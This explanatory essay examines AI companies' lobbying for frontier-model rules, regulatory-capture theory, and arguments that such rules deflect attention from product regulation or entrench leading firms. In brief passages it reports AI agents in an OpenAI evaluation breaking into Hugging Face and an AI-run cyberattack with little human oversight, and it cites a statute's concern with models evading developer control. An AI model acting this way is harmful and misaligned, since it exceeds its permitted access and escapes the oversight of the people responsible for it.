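# AI Industry Lobbying for Frontier-Model Rules, and Whether Such Rules Entrench the Leading Companies

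## Frontier models, products and regulatory capture

Frontier AI regulation means laws that put duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly to prevent catastrophes such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. Several of the companies that would be subject to these laws have asked for them, while telling lawmakers that AI products already on sale need little new regulation. Industries usually fight regulation, so why would one ask for it, and what difference does it make which rules it asks for?

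Whether AI rules entrench the leading companies depends partly on what the rules cover. Frontier rules are laws on companies that develop frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Product rules are laws on AI products and uses already on the market, such as companion chatbots, hiring tools and generated images.

### What a law can target

A legislature regulating AI must choose whether a law applies based on a property of the model, a property of the company that makes it, or how the model is used. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines the merits of each option.

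Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a law aimed at models is SB 1047, the California bill that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and, after an amendment, at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Developers of those models would have had to file safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. No research tied 10^26 operations to danger. Supporters of the bill treated the threshold as a rough marker for the generation of models after GPT-4, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it began to lose its usefulness almost immediately. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. It almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could beat many larger models at coding and mathematics.

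Ball and Ramakrishnan use HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, as their example of a law aimed at uses of AI. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system could materially affect a person's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. They argue that the bill's wording could plausibly have required an assessment from an employer just for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

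They prefer rules that target the company. They suggest a law covering any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, much as American law puts extra requirements on large banks. Such a law could cover conduct that has little to do with any one model, such as careless vetting of staff or poor protection of a valuable algorithm. They also argue that a high enough spending threshold would exempt small firms and so reduce the pressure towards market concentration. Whether it would depends on where the threshold is set and how fast the cost of competing rises towards it.

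Statutes mix these approaches. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

Frontier-model laws such as SB 53 also differ greatly from product rules in who bears the duty and what counts as harm. SB 53 binds the developer. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision; or a model evading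 the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 243, from the same year, covers companion chatbots, which are programs built to keep people company in conversation. It binds the chatbot's operator, even if the operator rents the model from another company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that operators must tell users they are talking to an AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must keep procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. Injured individuals can sue for damages of at least $1,000. SB 53's definition of catastrophe, by contrast, would not cover a chatbot that hurt thousands of people in separate conversations. A company that trains a frontier model and also runs a companion chatbot could owe duties under both laws.

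### Why an industry might want regulation

Economists had a theory of why industries seek regulation long before AI companies asked for it. In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state has the power to compel, which no company has, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from it: cash, control over entry by new rivals, restraints on substitute products, and fixed prices.

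Stigler's point about control over entry is the one that bears on AI. He noted that limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although, on the figures he used, $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as well. The refiners didn't ask for cash because they would have had to share it with every new firm that entered the business. Stigler proposed as a general hypothesis that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He cited interstate trucking, where the number of federally licensed carriers fell steadily while the freight they hauled grew immensely, even though more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year.

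Stigler also used trucking as an example of an old industry using regulation against a new technology. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, and to 14,000 pounds if they served only one. He found that states set looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat to the railways.

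People who cite Stigler against frontier rules tend to leave out his conclusion that politics tilts the benefits of regulation towards an industry's smaller members, who have more influence with legislators than their market share would give them. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 percent. His theory therefore predicts that regulation will protect firms inside an industry from those outside it, but it would take further argument to show that the leaders will benefit more than the rest.

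*George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though it has since become the usual name for his idea. The famous line has held up less well than the idea. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine on the economics of regulation, lists five core weaknesses of the article. The first is that Stigler overclaims, and the essay's main example is that line.

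Bruce Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*, written while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, adds to Stigler's account the people who want a rule because they think it is right. Yandle had gone to work in Washington in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew quite a bit, and that industries did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared he would get rid of them. He explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition for one day a week. Regulators are content because a closing law is easy to administer. The Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists* quotes Yandle's later conclusion that lasting social regulation comes about when "two distinctly different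 groups" both demand it.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied Yandle's model to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many of the advocates are "undoubtedly sincere". The model doesn't require anyone to lie or the two groups to meet. It also doesn't settle whether a law is good, because the bootleggers can profit from it whether or not the Baptists are right about drink.

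A rule can achieve its purpose and still hurt small firms. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose rereading of Stigler is the subject of Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), gave two American examples. Large established companies can bear the high cost of proving that new drugs are safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but many smaller banks left the business because of the expense. Showing that a frontier law favours large developers is therefore not enough to show that it leaves the public worse off.

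### Capture that weakens the rules

In Stigler's account, industry gets more regulation than the public needs, but capture can also leave it with less. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call it "corrosive capture" when organised firms make a rule or its enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. They think this kind has caused most of the alarm in recent decades, and one of their examples is relevant to AI. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders. This preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, left the lenders with less regulation than before.

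Carpenter and Moss also suspect that firms unite more easily behind deregulation. Businesses generally welcome lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry helps some members of an industry at the expense of others, who can be expected to object. If that is right, calls for stricter rules will come more often from particular companies than from a whole industry.

Carpenter and Moss set a strict standard for proving capture. Someone who alleges it should offer an account of the public interest that others could contest, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it. Motive alone is not enough, and neither is the fact that a company benefits. Stigler was willing to infer a law's purpose from its effects, and Carpenter and Moss blame much of what went wrong with later research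 on that practice. They concede that their standard may miss some real cases, but judge that researchers have far more often found capture where there was none.

They also consider the degree of capture. Capture can be so severe that the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. They expect that influence more often makes a rule less valuable but still worth having, in which case the sensible response is to repair it.

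### What policy experts see in AI

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of regulatory capture in AI policy, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through an identifiable mechanism. By this definition, a bad law that no company influenced isn't capture, and neither is a good law that companies lobbied for.

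The researchers catalogued 15 mechanisms, from campaign donations to social ties. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews about which of these mattered in AI. The interviewees worked in government, research and civil society, mostly on US policy, though four interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

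Agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies fund or promote researchers whose work then reaches policymakers, came up in ten. Information management, the selective release or withholding of facts that only the companies hold, came up in nine. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, described a form of agenda-setting close to what critics of frontier rules allege. The researcher said that text and image generation get attention while police and military uses of the same models get little, and that developers say those uses have nothing to do with them.

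Most of the experts interviewed worried that industry influence would lead to rules that were too weak, or to no rules at all. Most commentary on AI, by contrast, uses "regulatory capture" to mean Stigler's case, in which leading firms back strict rules to keep others out. The interviewees also feared lopsided rules, which would serve some public goals and neglect others. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and the shifting of duties from the developers of models to the businesses that deploy them. Only three interviewees discussed the use of policy to affect competition, and two of them played it down. One said that developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, which is no longer true. The other thought such barriers irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

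Some of what the experts reported fits neither of the familiar criticisms. They said companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models, which is the reverse of asking for frontier rules to escape product rules. They also gave different reasons why a company might support regulation. One interviewee believed some firms put public safety first. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law, so that its competitors would have to meet the same standard while it spent little more itself.

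In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people chosen for their expertise. The interviews can't establish what companies have done since, and the experts were giving their impressions of industry's aims. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and the researchers warn readers against concluding that it was. They add that some accusations of capture seem to serve the interests of the companies making them, which is a fair caution about investors and rival developers who denounce frontier rules as regulatory capture.

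### Two separate charges

Critics of the companies make two charges and often conflate them. The deflection charge is that companies promote rules for future systems to avoid rules on present products. The entrenchment charge is that frontier rules would protect the leading companies from competition. In the terms of the capture literature, deflection would leave the public with too little regulation of products, and entrenchment would be a version of Stigler's barrier to entry.

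Frontier-model rules could distract lawmakers from regulating AI products without entrenching the leading companies, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the leading companies promote a frontier law to keep a legislature from regulating their products. The law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and the legislature spends its session on it, so a bill on hiring tools dies for lack of time. The companies have avoided a product rule, but the frontier law has imposed no costs on start-ups. Now suppose instead that the legislature passes strict rules on hiring tools and chatbots, and also requires an expensive licence to train a frontier model. The leaders can afford the licence and a newcomer can't, so the law entrenches the leaders even though it hasn't distracted the legislature from regulating products.

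The charges that frontier rules are a diversion and that they keep competitors out are somewhat at odds. A law that requires almost nothing makes a good diversion because a company gives up little by supporting it, but for the same reason it is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. A law strict enough to stop newcomers also burdens the leading companies that have to comply with it. A critic who makes both charges against one bill needs to explain how it can ask little of the leaders and still keep newcomers out. One possible answer is that a fixed cost can be trivial for a very large company and serious for one a hundredth of its size, but then the argument depends on what the bill costs and who has to pay.

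## The view that companies ask for future rules to avoid present ones

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He said the government might, for example, require licences and testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He also told the senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already released "vastly outweigh the risks". Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

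Six days later Altman and two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, set out the idea more fully in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. Below that level, companies and open-source projects would face no licences or audits. They accepted that someone must reduce the risks of current systems too, but thought those risks "commensurate with other Internet technologies". They warned that applying similar standards to today's technology would "water down the focus" on the future systems that worried them.

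By November 2025 OpenAI was asking for less regulation of both current and future AI. It wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that "almost all deployments of today's technology" should carry "minimal additional regulatory burdens" beyond existing law, and should not face different rules in 50 states. The company no longer proposed an inspectorate, and wrote that if superintelligence arrives quickly, typical regulation probably won't be able to do much and developers will need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments.

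Altman's testimony was less one-sided than these statements. Under questioning he agreed that people need to know when they are talking to an AI, called independent audits of a model's accuracy "a great idea", and said that some regulation of AI persuasion in elections would be "quite wise". These measures would all apply to products already on sale. He was vaguer where a rule might have cost OpenAI more. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to commit to not training on songwriters' copyrighted work without their consent, he spoke of working with artists but made no commitment. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, took a different position from Altman and urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

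### The argument in steps

Critics see AI companies' support for strict rules on future systems and light rules on current ones as a way to avoid regulation. They point to current harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination, the examples that open Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, argued in 2025 that fears of human extinction had "often eclipsed" such harms in policy fights and had drawn attention away from both passing new laws and enforcing existing ones.

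The argument has four premises, which its holders rarely set out together:

1. A rule about systems that nobody has built yet costs its supporters little today.
2. A rule about products on sale costs money now, because it limits what a company can sell or forces it to change the product.
3. Legislators have limited time, so a session they spend on frontier models leaves less for hiring tools and chatbots.
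4. The people who know most about a future system are the people building it, so lawmakers turn to them for advice, and they end up choosing which problems lawmakers discuss.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supplied some evidence that rules for future models cost companies little in the present. In 2023 it published a voluntary policy of adding safeguards as its models reached set levels of danger, and told customers that the policy "will not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products". A statute could be harsher, but one that copied the policy would have cost Anthropic very little that year.

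Amba Kak of AI Now said in Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". People outside the developer, such as rejected applicants and their lawyers, can testify to a committee about an employer's use of a hiring tool, but a system that doesn't exist yet has no victims who could testify. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024, who had watched policymaking closely, named agenda-setting more often than any other route of industry influence, which gives this premise some support.

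The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known holders of this view, do not dismiss long-term risks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, agreeing that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real risks, though not in the way the letter implied. Techdirt quoted Narayanan as calling the letter's long-term concerns valid but "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms".

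### With intent and without

By using the word "strategically", Narayanan alleges a purpose. O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, does the same in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, where he calls the turn from present harms to hypothetical ones a "sleight of hand" that is "neither accidental nor benign". He argues that by making catastrophe the centre of debate, the companies cast themselves as the reluctant guardians whom everyone else must rely on. He sees the results in government, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but put its most forceful duties on the largest models, and Britain's creation of a taskforce focused on extreme risks.

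O'Sullivan's own history of the idea weakens the allegation. He traces it from Cold War strategists, through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has funded AI safety research and placed people in government. Much of that happened before any company had a chatbot that regulation could affect. A well-funded movement that sincerely believed its warnings could have produced the same taskforces.

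Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group, compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, advertised the catastrophe their own product might cause, which even the nuclear industry never tried. His evidence is mostly timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the EU's AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praising the voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril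 writes that the executives may have agreed on this strategy at a secret meeting, but more likely they saw that the story worked and pushed ahead with it.

The timing is weak evidence of intent, because AI had only recently come to wide public attention. Senator Josh Hawley said at Altman's hearing that nobody could have held it a year earlier, since the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Officials who had just tried ChatGPT had their own reason to take larger risks seriously. The pause letter also came from a non-profit, and a pause would have been expensive for the leading developers if they had observed it. None did, which Kayser-Bril counts against the executives who signed. The AI Act also became law with rules on present uses. Lobbying records would be better evidence of intent, and OpenAI did lobby EU officials over how the Act would treat its models.

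In another version of this view, talk of future risks can displace present rules even if nobody intends it. A scientist who sincerely warns a committee about extinction for an hour takes up as much of its time as a cynical lobbyist would. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most tasks, as "the argument to end all other arguments", because anything that might hasten or control it takes priority over everything else. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed data centres' harm to the climate by arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change and that AGI is the best hope of solving it. AI Now thinks that warnings of extinction often have the same effect as such optimism, because both portray AI as all-powerful.

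Carpenter and Moss's proposed standard of proof for capture requires that an industry meant to shift policy. If companies' requests for future rules head off present ones unintentionally, that isn't capture by this standard, but it could still leave the public with too few product rules. The remedy would then lie with legislators, who could set aside time for product bills and hear from people other than developers, whether or not Altman believes his own warnings.

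AI Now's leaders have also described how a weak law could block a stronger one even if legislators had the time and attention to pass it. In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly opposed the ban and called for federal transparency rules. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) welcomed his opposition and agreed that companies should disclose more, but they feared a federal law that required basic disclosure and stopped states from going further.

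Proponents of this view cite a precedent from 2019, when campaigners wanted bans on facial recognition in policing. Several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to supporting it, and Washington state eventually passed a law, with Microsoft's backing, that relied on optional audits and consultation. The law and the proposed bans dealt with the same product in the same years. The case therefore shows a company backing a mild rule where campaigners wanted a ban, but it does not show that companies trade future rules for present ones.

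### Safety techniques that keep a company outside the law

A company can also reduce its legal exposure through what it builds. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 when writing about file-sharing software. They distinguish mechanisms of change, which influence future law, from mechanisms of avoidance, which are technical choices that reduce the burden of existing law by making a breach harder to detect or by achieving the same result through conduct that the law doesn't cover.

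Their clearest case of avoidance is a 2018 deal between Google and Mastercard. Google knew which of its users had seen an advertisement, and Mastercard knew what its cardholders had bought in shops, so combining their records would show whether an online advertisement had led to a sale. But privacy laws generally apply when a company handles personally identifiable information, and swapping names and purchases would plainly have counted. The companies instead used private set intersection, a method by which two parties encrypt their lists and find the entries they share without reading each other's records. Google said that the encryption prevented both it and its partners from seeing identifiable information about each other's users. If encrypted records are not personal information, the argument goes, the privacy duties never arise, and Google gets the commercial value of the combined data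 without them.

Yew and Judge argue that a regulator who asks only whether a technique protects privacy will miss its effect on which laws apply. Encryption can keep card records private and also let an advertising business do something that privacy law might otherwise have restricted. They do not claim that the encryption failed or that companies use such techniques insincerely. The example doesn't involve future systems, so by itself it supports only the general idea that a real protection can also help a company avoid legal restrictions.

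Yew and Judge come closer to the frontier debate when they discuss model evaluations, the tests developers run for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on such tests in their voluntary safety policies to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Yet in 2023 OpenAI described the science of evaluating AI risks as "nascent", and in 2024 Amodei, writing about California's frontier-model bill, SB 1047, called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see these two positions as reinforcing each other, with the tests treated as rigorous enough for the public to trust the companies' own commitments but too new for a legislature to write into law.

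That argument worked against a frontier bill, so it doesn't show that companies use frontier rules to shield their products from present ones. It also undermines Kayser-Bril's contrast with tobacco, because cigarette companies asked for more research before legislation, and AI companies have done the same on evaluations.

### What has to be true

This argument assumes that frontier rules would burden companies little, but AI Now's own evidence casts doubt on that. It describes SB 1047 as a narrow bill that asked for basic documentation and review from the largest developers, yet says much of the industry fought it with all its might. Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against the bill within fifteen months. AI Now takes this as proof that the earlier support was hollow, and it may have been, but a company that fights a bill presumably expects the bill to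 burden it. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that companies like frontier rules while the rules are vague and like them less once someone drafts the text. Anthropic's conduct fits this only partly, since it first opposed the bill and later told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain.

The premise that product rules hurt more has better support. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the technical documents of seven leading model families from 2022 to 2025 for mentions of different risks. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the start, while biological and cyber threats gained attention over the last two years. The documents therefore cover some present harms, but they largely leave out addiction and the loss of skills through over-reliance. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that companies have no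 apparent economic reason to encourage people to use their products less. A keyword search can't show what a company did about a risk, and they acknowledge that their explanation rests heavily on their own perception. Still, the pattern suggests that the attention a harm gets depends on how much it costs to address, and only loosely on whether it is present or future.

Frontier bills may take up time that would have gone to product bills, but experiments on whether talk of catastrophe distracts people test only part of that claim. Altman's hearing covered jobs, songwriters' rights and a polling address that ChatGPT had made up, as well as licences for powerful models. Durbin said that bills on the abuse of children through social media had waited almost two decades for attention, and Blackburn complained that there was still no national privacy law. Concern about superintelligence can't explain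 those failures. To show that it explains the failures since 2023, a critic would need to find product bills that were likely to pass but lost their place to frontier bills.

Besides the four premises, the conclusion depends on a value judgement, because even a proven diversion harms the public only if the product rules lost were worth more than the frontier rules gained. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) defended that ranking in their reply to the extinction warning that von der Leyen later repeated. They supposed that most of its signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, the harms already under way should come first. They added that nobody should trust a society to handle future systems if it won't do the hard work of handling present ones.

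The case for putting present harms first gets weaker as the dangers that frontier rules address arrive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that asks for rules on models that can attack computer networks is now asking for rules on models it already runs. The break-in is consistent with Narayanan's position, since he listed information security among the present harms in 2023. It is harder to reconcile with the view that frontier rules address only speculative dangers, or with OpenAI's 2023 assurance that the risks of its systems at the time were like those of other internet technologies.

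## The view that frontier rules protect the leading companies

Most critics who say that frontier rules protect the leading companies want less regulation of AI, at least of the models themselves. They suspect that the companies ask for licences and testing to make frontier AI too expensive for anyone else to enter. Critics who call the rules a diversion point to the same requests, but usually want more regulation.

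Three weeks after Altman's Senate hearing, the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source (strictly, open-weight) models. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports an interview the next month in which he said that large companies wanted a barrier that would force anyone in the AI business to have "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to tell Confino which companies he meant.

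### Different versions of the charge

Those who share Andreessen's suspicion disagree about what is wrong with frontier rules and what should replace them. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025) presents his own firm's position that government should regulate how people use AI, not how they develop it, and that a five-person company shouldn't have to meet standards written for trillion-dollar companies. McCune blames the rules he opposes on a network of advocacy groups, which he says philanthropists and established corporations fund.

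The R Street Institute argues that competition gives AI companies a reason to ask the state for relief. By its account, the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023. The institute would rather leave AI to private governance, such as voluntary standards bodies and insurers that charge more for riskier models. The changing lead and falling prices also suggest that the leading companies had not yet obtained much protection from government.

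For Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, the main issue is who controls information. Futurism reported that in 2023 he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Later, Anthropic described a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher rules. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun replied that such companies were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would disadvantage open models. He made his fullest case in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). He argued that democracy and cultural diversity will suffer if a handful of companies' assistants supply most of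 what people read, and that limiting access to AI is like limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. On this view, a frontier rule could do harm even if every start-up could afford to comply with it.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who once led Google's Brain research team, supports regulating AI products rather than models. In late 2023 he submitted the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a Senate forum on AI, calling for good rules on medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars. He compared regulating models by size to regulating electric motors by horsepower. A bigger motor can do more damage, he argued, but a small one can also power a dangerous medical device, so the law should regulate the device. He thought large companies that would rather not compete with open-source software had an interest in spreading fear, because licences and reporting duties would "pull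 up the ladder" behind them. He also warned that worries about catastrophe may distract Congress and the White House from products that are actually risky.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His next sentence, quoted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay saying that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. According to 404 Media, the essay asked AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses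 Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing". Amodei also rebutted the charge within a week, and *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, an investor, defended the company.

The post is weak evidence. It asserts a motive, which Carpenter and Moss consider insufficient to prove capture, and the essay that prompted it asked for openness, which would do little to keep competitors out. R Street counted more than 1,500 AI-related bills in state legislatures in a single year, which is hard to blame mainly on one company. Sacks later broadened the accusation. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* quotes him saying in 2026 that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted government to eliminate their open-source competition. That September,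 he accused them of trying to form a cartel.

In July 2026, Hugging Face signed an open letter that urged Washington not to hinder open-weight models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published the letter. According to BetaKit, it argued that open-weight models strengthen competition and give customers more control. Boys Club lists Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla among the other signatories.

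### How a safety rule could keep rivals out

The strongest form of the entrenchment argument is that much of the cost of complying with a frontier rule is fixed, which puts smaller companies at a disadvantage whatever anyone's motives. A safety plan, a set of tests and a legal team cost a company roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If they cost $10 million a year, that is 10 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, and 0.02 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied this reasoning after Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all published proposals for outside testing of frontier models. It noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a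 much steeper climb".

Frontier laws try to exempt small developers by setting a threshold. Ng's best-known objection is that fewer developers will be exempt over time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting duties by computing power, and Ng (2023) responded the next day. Ajit Jaokar's *Regulatory Capture* quotes him: "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch." As computing gets cheaper, more companies reach a threshold set at a fixed number of operations, including small ones without a compliance department. Borella (2023) estimated that computing power per dollar grows about tenfold every few years. If that growth takes four years, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost $10 million in four years and $1 million in eight. Ng added that reporting requirements tend to grow, and asked his readers whether the tax code had become simpler over time.

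Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were less worried about the same order. Every open model at the time fell well below its threshold of 10^26 operations, and in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that a registry was no "deal breaker" for open models. They acknowledged that a registry could be a step towards licensing or liability, and that nobody knew whether the threshold would change.

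Ng's objection applies to any law that counts only operations. It is weaker against SB 1047 as amended, which would have stopped covering a run of a given size once its computing cost less than $100 million. The objection also applies to SB 53's lighter duties, which depend on operations alone, but the law's heaviest duties also depend on revenue, which cheaper computing doesn't by itself increase. Ng reasons similarly in his own proposal for products. He would ask more of a company with 100 million users than of one with 100, partly because companies with many users can usually afford to comply.

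The R Street Institute argues that AI models are so complex that legislators and regulators must rely on the industry's expertise, which gives companies a chance to shape the legal definitions that determine who bears the costs. Adam Thierer, an analyst there, has observed that established AI companies often write the rules that govern them. The large companies have already organised politically, whereas people who have yet to found a company have nobody to represent them. Hassabis has proposed a standards body that the industry would fund under federal oversight. Engineers from a leading lab who sat on such a body could, in good faith, write its tests around what their employer already does. Yet if industry influence weakens the standard instead, as most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared, it will be cheap for newcomers to meet too.

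If a law requires developers to keep control of a model after release, a closed company can comply by spending money, but an open-weight developer can't comply at all. Amodei has argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports. Exempting models below a threshold only postpones the problem if open models stay close behind closed ones. Supporters of open models see this lack of control as the models' main strength, because no single company can decide who uses them. Amodei's argument may justify a strict rule, but that rule may still remove the leading companies' cheapest competitors.

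A recent philosophical paper, Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves". This is narrower than the definition Wei and colleagues use, because the gain must be unjust. Metcalf notes that AI safety rules have wide support among researchers, politicians and the public, but warns that rules on new technology are susceptible to capture and that AI safety has enormous potential for it. R Street suggests that popularity might make things worse, because a company that seeks an advantage through a popular cause runs less risk of a public outcry. Metcalf found that only a few authors had warned of the problem, describes the injustices that captured safety rules are likely to create, and criticises a few proposals for preventing them.

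Fear of regulatory capture can also be a reason to regulate sooner. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that a concentrated market raises the financial stakes for AI companies, which could increase their already substantial lobbying and make every other policy less effective. It therefore counts capture among the reasons to consider setting rules in advance. R Street has much the same worry but argues for keeping government out.

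### Audits or liability

The conservative columnist Erick Erickson argued in Townhall in September 2026 that a large company should prefer audits to product liability, the duty to pay for harm a product causes. He reasoned that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company absorbs easily, while liability grows with how much people use the product. His column followed an essay in which Amodei called for outside auditing of frontier labs but did not mention product liability.

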